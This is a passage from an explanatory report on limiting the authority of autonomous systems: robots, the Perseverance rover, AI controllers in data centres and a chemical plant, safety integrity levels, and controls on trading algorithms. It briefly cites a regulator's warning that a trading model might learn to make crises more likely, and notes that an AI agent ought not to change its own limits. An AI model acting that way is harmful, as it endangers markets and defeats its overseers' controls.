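These intervals allow for chance but not for the choice of tasks. The 31 successes in 35 trials come from *VioLA* (2026), which tested a humanoid five times on each of seven tasks. An eighth task, at which the robot failed all five times, lowers the rate from 89 to 77.5 per cent. *ManipScope* (2026) ran 100 trials per task and found that one model put a box of tea on a stand 67 times but in a skillet only 26 times. The intervals for these two results are far apart, so the skillet task is almost certainly harder for the model, and a company could honestly advertise either figure.

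Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which is easier than driving the distances needed to test cars. Memo takes a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per fold, so 3,000 folds would take one robot about 111 hours, or ten robots about 11 hours.

However, 3,000 folds in one home would show only how the robot performs in that home. When measuring how often new homes are too difficult for the robot, each home counts as one trial, because whatever makes a kitchen difficult will be there on every attempt. Showing that fewer than 1 home in 100 is too difficult would take about 300 homes, with the robot coping in all of them. Success in three homes, the number in the π0.5 test, would still be consistent with up to 63 per cent of homes being too difficult. The number of sites is therefore usually more informative than the number of trials, and companies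 should report both.

### Robots that fall when switched off

A success rate for folding or tidying does not measure danger, because a robot can fail harmlessly by leaving a shirt on the table or complete its task after knocking over a child. The robots in the π0.5 tests had no collision detection, and the model sent its targets straight to the motor controllers. Researchers standing nearby can accept that risk, but a family would need protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as a runtime monitor.

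Factories protect people from an ordinary industrial arm by putting a fence around it. Opening the gate stops the arm and cuts the power to its motors, while brakes hold the joints in place. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers both the robot and its installation. The 2025 edition also incorporates earlier guidance for robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on how hard they may press or strike someone.

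A walking robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples stiffly, like a uniform pole of length L, its head reaches the ground at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

or about 25 km/h. Anyone within 1.7 metres is in danger. The robot can reduce the impact by crouching first, but only if its sensors, motors and balance software still work. The emergency stop for a fenced arm relies on very little equipment, whereas a humanoid needs much of its most complicated equipment to work during the emergency.

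Existing standards don't fully cover industrial robots that actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't apply in industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will set requirements for these robots. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, so its requirements could change.

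Even the finished standard won't cover a humanoid robot in someone's home. The German standards body DIN, which lists the project for European adoption, gives household robots as an example of non-industrial use. The omission is awkward because a family can't keep untrained people away from a robot the way a factory can.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers industrial and household machines. It requires an outside body to assess certain systems that perform a safety function using machine learning and can change their behaviour over time. A learned model that only folds shirts would not qualify if a conventional circuit handled emergency stops. A learned balance controller that keeps a humanoid from falling on people might qualify, depending on how regulators interpret the regulation's word "evolve". Until ISO 25785-1 is complete, a manufacturer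 of such a robot has no standard written for its kind of machine and has to argue directly from the regulation's general requirements.

### Driving on Mars

NASA has given a robot wide autonomy in terrain that nobody has visited. Its Perseverance rover had driven about 90 per cent of its distance on Mars autonomously by its 1,312th Martian day, compared with about 6.2 per cent for the older Curiosity rover, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). People choose the destination, and the onboard software, AutoNav, finds a route between boulders and steep slopes, as Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* explains. In December 2025, NASA also tried using generative AI to choose the intermediate points along the route, which human planners normally choose.

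Perseverance's driving record alone would not justify this much autonomy. The rover had driven 42.2 kilometres by June 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). If it still drove itself for 90 per cent of the distance, about 38 of those kilometres were autonomous. By the rule of three, driving that far without a mission-ending mistake shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that such mistakes happen less than once every 13 kilometres or so, which no regulator would accept from a taxi.

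The rover's surroundings are the main reason its autonomy is justified. Nothing on Mars steps into its path, and a mistake can't injure anyone. If AutoNav finds no safe route, the rover can stop and wait a day for instructions without falling over or blocking emergency vehicles. Operators study the area in images from orbit before they choose a destination, and stereo cameras can measure the shapes of the main hazards. The rover can also drive slowly. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), its record drive covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours 24 minutes, or about 1.6 metres per minute.

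NASA also has no good alternative to letting the rover drive itself. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover around a rock in real time. Without autonomy, it would cover much less ground.

These conditions make unfamiliar terrain manageable but don't prevent every surprise. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, broke through a firm-looking crust into soft sand. Stopping could not free it, and it never got out.

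Household robots have few of these advantages, but their makers can recreate some. They can give a robot a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power and light arms that move slowly, and program it to leave a task unfinished when it can't find a safe way to continue. Such a robot might clear the table more slowly than a humanoid, but its owner would need much less evidence that it is safe before leaving it alone in an unfamiliar kitchen.

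## How much control do AI systems hold in factories, power grids and other plants?

An industrial plant, like a driverless metro, faces few surprises. Its engineers know every pump and valve, and strangers can't wander in. But the weather changes, raw materials vary and equipment wears out, and a mistake can start a fire or release something toxic. Most AI in plants therefore only gives warnings or advice. In two well-documented cases, AI has direct control. One system runs cooling equipment and the other runs a pair of valves. Both work within limits that engineers set, and people can switch them off at any time.

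### Control, optimisation and shutdown

Plants usually have three layers of automation. *Basic control* keeps a quantity such as temperature or liquid level at a target, called the set point. The usual method is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which dates from 1922. The controller calculates the error e, the difference between the set point and the measurement, and moves a valve by an amount

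u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms in a PID controller respond to the present error, the error that has built up and how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the constants that weight these terms. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, explains that PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, so experienced operators have to step in when, for example, rain suddenly cools the plant.

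*Optimisation* sits above basic control. Advanced process control, a common form of it, uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant will respond and sends new set points to the PID controllers. It can run the plant closer to its limits, but it adapts badly to large changes in raw materials or machinery.

The *safety system* should have its own sensors, logic and valves. It acts only when the process goes outside fixed limits. If the pressure gets too high, for example, it closes the fuel valve regardless of commands from the other layers, much as the simple controller takes over in a Simplex design.

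*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI in each part of a plant. *Operational technology* means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

| Part of the plant | Example uses of AI |
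|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Supply data for training models |
| Local controllers | Spot anomalies, balance loads, keep equipment in a known safe state |
| Supervision of one process | Detect early signs of faults and alert operators |
| Supervision of the whole site | Predict maintenance needs, recommend actions to operators |
| Business networks | Improve workflows, analyse plant data, detect cyberattacks |

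Only the local controllers in this list use AI to act on equipment. CISA says that predictive models are typically used in the plant itself, while large language models are usually used in the business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's system at first only made recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past temperatures, pump speeds, power use and set points. One group of networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy its computers used. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not push the building past its operating limits. In a live data centre, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent, which reduced the building's total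 energy overhead by 15 per cent.

The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could act by itself. By 2018 it did, as Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain:

1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards any action it is not confident about.
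3. From the rest, it picks the actions that use least energy and satisfy a list of limits written by the operators.
4. The data centre's own control system checks those actions against a separate set of limits and then carries them out.

If the AI breaks a limit, or an operator switches it off, conventional rules on site take over smoothly.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. They had confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range later. The gap between this 30 per cent and the 40 per cent from the advisory stage does not show how much saving they gave up, because the two figures use different measures.

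They credit the growth to additional training data. The nine months also included a winter, and one operator praised the AI for using cold weather to chill the water further. Their post doesn't explain how the comparison with past performance accounts for the season, so some of the growth may have come from the weather.

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that an AI had taken control of cooling at several of Google's data centres, but the performance figures are Google's own. In 2022, Jerry Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from a related system at two commercial buildings. These savings are useful, but they suggest that results from Google's data centres do not fully transfer to other sites.

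### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI system directly sets valve openings, which is normally the job of basic control. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level, and as much of the column's heat as possible should come from waste heat instead of steam. Conventional control couldn't balance these aims, so operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

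Yokogawa and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, automated the task with *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. They granted it authority in stages:

1. The software practised on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers checked its choices against past operating data, including data from earlier problems. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, they trained it again.
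3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations for the real column and typed in the settings they accepted.
4. The software then moved the valves itself, within fixed rules and with the plant's existing alarms and shutdown systems active.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI system ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. After about a year of trials, the plant adopted it permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the system had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. All these results come from the companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article about them.

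The companies' accounts also differ on whether the model was replaced after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new, more stable version began operating after the shutdown in spring 2022. Both could be true if they describe different modifications, but if they describe the same one, the 35-day record belongs to an earlier version and is weaker evidence of how well a single model copes with change.

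During those 35 days, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were evidently told no, since the AI ran to the end. The absence of manual takeovers therefore partly reflects a decision to leave the system alone. Similarly, a test car may have few disengagements because its driver trusts it.

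Taken at face value, 840 hours without a takeover imply, by the rule of three, that the column needs a takeover less often than about once every 12 days. Four years without a problem would lower that limit to about one every 16 months, if the model had stayed the same. Even the lower limit would be very poor for a safety system, but the plant does not use the AI as one. If the AI chooses a bad setting, the likely result is wasted steam or spoiled product, as long as the safety system works.

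The Yokkaichi plant's fallback relies on operators who may be out of practice after four years of automation. Its staff return to the control system that needed an operator to adjust two valves every 15 minutes, whereas Google returns to automatic rules.

### Advice and control in power grids and nuclear plants

Grid operators and nuclear plants have announced AI tools that mainly advise staff. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of software that reads and summarises reports of equipment outages. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, also in California, began installing a generative AI system in 2024 to help staff search technical documents. As announced, neither tool sends commands to equipment. A wrong summary could still lead an operator to switch off the wrong line, but the operator can check the summary first.

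Equipment makers may give AI some control over a plant without the owner clearly deciding to allow it. CISA reports that suppliers increasingly build AI, such as models that predict changes in a grid's frequency, into their devices. A frequency prediction shown on a screen is advice, but it becomes control if the device uses it to change a generator's output. CISA advises owners to require suppliers by contract to disclose AI features and let the owner disable them.

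Direct control is also harder to justify in a grid than in a distillation column because a grid has no safe way to stop. When voltage rose in Spain on 28 April 2025, generators disconnected to avoid damage. Each disconnection made the problem worse for the rest, and almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal soon lost power. Investigators did not blame AI, but an AI controller would have the same problem, because a fallback that protects one power station can endanger the rest of the grid. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel initially still gives off 6 or 7 per cent of the heat it produces at full power, so cooling must continue.

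### Safety integrity levels

Engineers rate a shutdown system by how often it fails when the plant needs it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for process plants, define four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). If the safety system fails on a demand (an occasion when it has to act), there is an accident, so

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

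| Level | Failures per demand | Years per accident at 1 demand a year | Years per accident at 10 demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Suppose a plant needs its safety system to prevent an accident once a year, and the system fails once in every 1,000 demands. The plant will have one accident per 1,000 years on average. If a new AI optimiser saves energy by running the process closer to its limits, and this raises the demands to ten a year, the average will rise to one accident per 100 years, even though the safety system is unchanged and still meets its specification.

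To get back to one accident per 1,000 years, the owner would need protection that fails only once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 30,000 tests without failure instead of 3,000. An AI controller can also make a plant safer by holding the process steadier, which reduces the number of demands. Owners can find out whether the controller raises or lowers that number by counting demands before and after they install it. Google and Yokogawa published their energy savings, but not how often safety limits intervened.

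The multiplication is too pessimistic for some hardware faults. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks once in 500 years on average, and staff test it every year. A stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months on average, which gives the 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. Even with ten demands a year, the valve can't cause accidents more often than it sticks, so the plant has about one accident per 550 years instead of one per 100. This is why IEC 61508 rates safety systems by dangerous failures per hour when they face more than one demand a year. The simple multiplication suits a design flaw better, such as one that defeats the protection in one out of 1,000 types of emergency, because each new emergency might be of that type.

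### A shared sensor or a shared assumption

The calculation also assumes that whatever causes a demand doesn't also disable the protection. Suppose the controller and the shutdown system of a distillation column read the same level sensor, and it sticks at a low reading. The controller lets in more liquid, and the shutdown system doesn't act because the column appears nearly empty.

If only 1 in 100 of the yearly demands comes from a fault in the shared sensor, the accident rate is

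0.99 × 1/1,000 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011 per year

or one accident per 91 years instead of one per 1,000. Making the rest of the shutdown system perfect would only improve this to one per 100 years, whereas a separate sensor would deal with the main problem.

Separate sensors can still be wrong in the same way if they rely on the same assumption. Many level gauges measure the height of a liquid from its pressure or buoyancy, so their readings depend on its density. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a gauge calibrated for a different density showed the level in a distillation tower falling while the tower was overfilling. A separate high-level alarm also failed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. An AI controller that relied on the gauge might have kept filling the tower too, and a second gauge with the same calibration would have given the same wrong reading.

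AI adds other ways for a controller and its safeguards to depend on the same assumption. If engineers use one simulator both to train a controller and to choose its safety limits, an error in the simulator affects both. Google's two sets of limits give some protection against a mistake in either set, but if both use the same faulty temperature reading, both will allow the same bad action.

### What CISA and its partners advise

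CISA recommends that owners first consider whether established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, CISA advises them to test it away from the live plant, keep a record of every component that depends on it, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that operators learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

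The guidance is more restrictive about direct control, advising owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. It also says AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, because they can invent plausible but false information.

Neither the Google system nor the one in Yokkaichi needs a person to approve each action. Google dropped that requirement because it took too much work, and approving valve settings every 15 minutes takes a person almost as much effort as choosing them. The advice is easier to follow if people approve the limits and every software change, and let the AI act freely within those limits. This is acceptable only where operators have time to respond when the AI reaches a limit, or where an independent system responds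 for them.

CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside software lasting access to the plant's systems. A cloud system that returns commands every five minutes, as Google's did in 2018, needs a route back into the plant, which an attacker might also use. An on-site AI controller avoids that risk. All of this guidance is voluntary for plant owners.

### How safety standards treat AI

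A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, called ISO/IEC TR 5469, goes into more detail about AI and safety systems. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces it in full. The report notes that established safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some forbid it. It sorts uses of AI by their effect on the safety system:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
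|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions, as with fault diagnosis |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation and control |

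The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. A deep learning model is likely to fall into Class II or III, even if the ordinary code that runs it belongs to Class I.

The report gives an AI that changes the number of demands on a safety system as an example of level C. The controller in Yokkaichi probably belongs there, even though it is separate from the shutdown system. Separation stops it from interfering with the shutdown system, but it could still drive the column towards a dangerous level more often. The report's example scheme accepts any class of AI at level D, including AI that continues to learn in use. At level C, it has no solution for Class III and allows learning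 only during development. Owners therefore have an incentive to claim level D, and should have to support that claim with a count of demands on the safety system.

The report describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set some. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists what those requirements will cover, including both AI used inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect systems run by AI. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft in spring 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

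The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and IEC says the third edition will clarify how the standard applies to AI. The draft published by BSI, the British standards body, covers Class I software, and Class II software if it also meets the requirements of TS 22440, but not Class III. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027. Until then, a manufacturer that wants to put a neural network in a shutdown system has to make most of the safety argument itself.

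## How is authority limited in financial markets and supply chains?

Trading firms limit how much an algorithm may order, hold or lose because they can't list everything other traders might do. Unlike the weather that can disturb a chemical plant, those traders respond to what the algorithm does, often within milliseconds and with algorithms of their own. Companies that let software dispatch freight or buy inventory use some of the same limits, though they usually have more time to notice a mistake.

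### Why markets keep producing new situations

Developers usually test a trading algorithm first on past prices (backtesting). Those prices don't move when the algorithm trades. This hardly matters if the algorithm buys 1,000 shares of a large company, but an order for a million would push up the real price, and traders who detected the buying might buy ahead of it. A good backtest is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm will perform well on large orders.

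Firms that use similar models can also create market conditions that none of them has seen before. Suppose each of 100 firms has a model that signals "sell everything" on 5 per cent of days. If the models are independent, about five firms sell on a typical day, and the chance that 20 or more sell on a given day is about one in ten million. If all 100 firms use the same model, they all sell together on one day in 20. Each firm's selling record looks the same in both cases, so no firm could tell from its own record whether the others are using the same model.

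In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly that month. The sale lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds that trade on statistical models, and those funds then sold too.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010):

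1. At 2:32 pm a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time the sale took.
2. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them on. Trading volume rose, so the fund's algorithm sold faster.
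3. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more. Few other buyers were left.
4. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise.
5. Meanwhile many firms' systems had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so strangely. Some orders to sell met only "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

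The fund's algorithm had no price limit and no minimum time for the sale. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size that accounted for price and time took more than five hours. The volume target made things worse because volume is a poor measure of how many buyers there are. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 900. If they pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have arrived.

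CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the fund was selling. The second figure is a weak defence, since 9 per cent was the algorithm's target. CME Group's claim that its own controls worked is better supported, because the price steadied after the pause. Markets for individual shares had no equivalent pause across all exchanges at once.

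The fund was not the only cause. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Testing an algorithm only on orders that traders intended to fill would not have shown how it responded to orders like his.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traces the loss to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

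Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the order was complete. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

| Time | What went wrong | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
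| 2005 | Knight moved the counter | A retest of Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers | A check by a second technician |
| 8:01 am, 1 August | The system began sending staff emails, 97 in all, with the words "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them | An alert that someone had to answer |
| 9:30 am | For 212 customer orders, the eighth server kept sending small orders after it had filled them | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
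| Next few minutes | Managers saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit | A link that stopped new orders when the account passed its limit |
| Later that morning | Staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which switched on Power Peg there as well | A procedure for disconnecting a faulty system |

Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares and owing $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. The total, $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, averages about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second, but nothing enforced the limit.

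Many controls would not have detected the problem. The router made 4 million trades for 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares each, so no single order looked unusual. A limit on Knight's net position, purchases minus sales, would have counted only $350 million, about 5 per cent of purchases and sales combined. Knight limited how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the limit didn't apply to orders received before trading opened, including these 212.

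The SEC also criticised how Knight had handled an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Waymo's repeated entries into closed freeway lanes raise a similar concern that fixing one failure may not prevent the next. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which already required most of the missing controls.

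### Three limits and the errors they stop

Suppose a firm lets an algorithm trade a stock priced at $20 a share within three limits: 10,000 shares per order, a position of 50,000 shares, and a loss of $20,000 a day.

| Error | Order-size limit | Position limit | Loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm orders 1,000,000 shares instead of 1,000 | Blocks the order | Would also block it | Acts only after a loss |
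| It sends the same order for 1,000 shares over and over | Passes every order | Stops it after 50 orders | Acts only if the price falls |
| It repeatedly buys 1,000 shares at $20 and sells them at $19.90 | Passes every order | Never triggers, since the position keeps returning to zero | Stops it after 200 rounds, at $100 a round |

The loss limit takes effect only after the firm has lost money. If the algorithm holds 50,000 shares and the price falls from $20 to $15 on bad news before anyone can trade, the firm loses $250,000 despite its $20,000 loss limit. The position limit keeps that loss from being larger.

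These limits work even when nobody knows why the algorithm went wrong. Knight's router would have hit a limit on its total position whether the cause was old code, a bad model or a hacker. But each limit protects only one firm. If 100 firms each hold $50 million of the same shares, all within their limits, and their models all trigger sales at the same time, the firms will try to sell $5 billion together, more than the fund was selling in the flash crash.

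### Rules on trading algorithms

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, makes brokers responsible for every order they send to an exchange. Its adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010), requires controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear erroneous. Staff guidance, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (SEC, 2014), adds that the controls must be automatic if any electronic system is involved in making the trade. The broker must control them directly, so a customer can't loosen its own limits. An AI trading agent should likewise be unable to change its own limits.

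Under the rule, brokers choose their own limits and must be able to justify them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a report from the body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their business, or raise a limit during the day without making sure that it returns to its old level. Others run several separate controls and never consider them together. The rule excludes ordinary futures contracts, so it would not have covered the E-Mini sale that set off the flash crash, even if it had been in force.

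In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), usually called RTS 6, covers an algorithm from testing to shutdown:

- **Testing.** The firm tests in an environment separate from live trading. At least once a year, it must also check that its systems can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.
- **Release.** A person chosen by senior management authorises each new algorithm and each substantial update. Before release, the firm sets limits on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues.
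- **Order entry.** The chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price collars, which block orders too far from a set price, as well as limits on the value and size of orders and on the number of messages.
- **Shutdown.** A "kill functionality" lets the firm cancel all of its unexecuted orders immediately.

RTS 6 calls for cautious limits even when an algorithm has already worked well on another trading venue. This is sensible because the algorithm gets some authority at the new venue but can't do much damage while the firm learns how other participants respond there. The stress test is less convincing because its load is set at twice that of the firm's busiest day in the past six months, which makes it easy to pass after a quiet period.

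Cancelling orders also doesn't undo trades that have already happened. Knight's orders turned into trades almost at once, so a kill function that only cancelled waiting orders would still have left it with billions of dollars in shares. Knight needed to stop the router from sending new orders.

Firms and supervisors have not applied these rules uniformly. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026), which draws on a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls. ESMA says national practice had diverged on pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing. The briefing also discusses AI.

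### When stopping does harm

A *circuit breaker* is an exchange rule that halts trading for everyone when prices move too far. In the US, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent halts it for the rest of the day. Since the flash crash, individual shares have also had price bands. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes on every exchange.

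A halt gives people time to find out whether a price is a mistake, and the five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a very short one can help. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator then suspended it.

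Halting trading in some shares but not others can separate a fund's price from the value of the shares it holds. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares didn't know what some of those shares were worth, and several large funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

Stopping does the most harm when *market makers* do it separately but at the same time. These firms continually offer to buy and sell, and profit from the difference between the two prices. A market maker whose software detects strange prices can protect itself by withdrawing its offers. Many did so in the flash crash, and the volume of offers to buy E-Mini contracts near the current price fell to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. Each withdrawal made prices stranger and gave the remaining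 firms more reason to leave. Spain's generators similarly disconnected to protect themselves in the 2025 blackout, which gave others more reason to disconnect.

A regulator that required every AI trading system to shut down in unfamiliar conditions could make crashes worse. It would be better to require market makers' systems to reduce their authority gradually, by offering to trade fewer shares with a wider gap between buying and selling prices, and to let the exchange decide when to halt all trading. The drawback is that firms would have to keep trading in conditions their models weren't designed for, so they would need small position limits and enough capital to absorb some losses.

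### Bank guidance and correlated models

For 15 years, the main US guidance on models in banking was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance recommends that banks validate a model before using it, compare its output with actual outcomes, and have independent experts challenge it. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices.

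The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose their own controls for it. It covers other kinds of AI, but excludes rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it. Power Peg would probably have fallen under that second exclusion, and the rule to sell 9 per cent of recent volume might have too, so a firm that controlled only what the guidance calls models could leave both uncontrolled.

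The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said in a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that regulators were trying to find out how banks were coping with systems such as Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A request for information imposes no rules, so US banks had no specific federal guidance on how much authority to give an AI agent.

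The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess their models together as well as individually, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. A bank can do this for its own models but can't see its competitors' models. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using a few similar AI models could take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. The committee presented both as possible risks and did not report that either had occurred.

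There is little evidence on how much autonomy financial firms have given AI. In a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in late 2024, firms said that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. In August 2025 the FCA reviewed firms that trade with their own money and found that their controls on algorithms had improved since 2018, but that some firms still had gaps. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. Authorities would need to know which firms rely on the same models, and in which markets, to judge how likely those firms are to trade in the same way.

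### Driverless trucks

A truck on a fixed freight route has a narrower operational design domain than a city taxi. Aurora, a US company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025, by day and in good weather. It added night driving that summer and a roughly 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso in the autumn. In early 2026 it extended the service to Phoenix and began driverless trips in rain, fog and high wind. Kodiak started on private roads in the Texas oilfields, where there is far less traffic.

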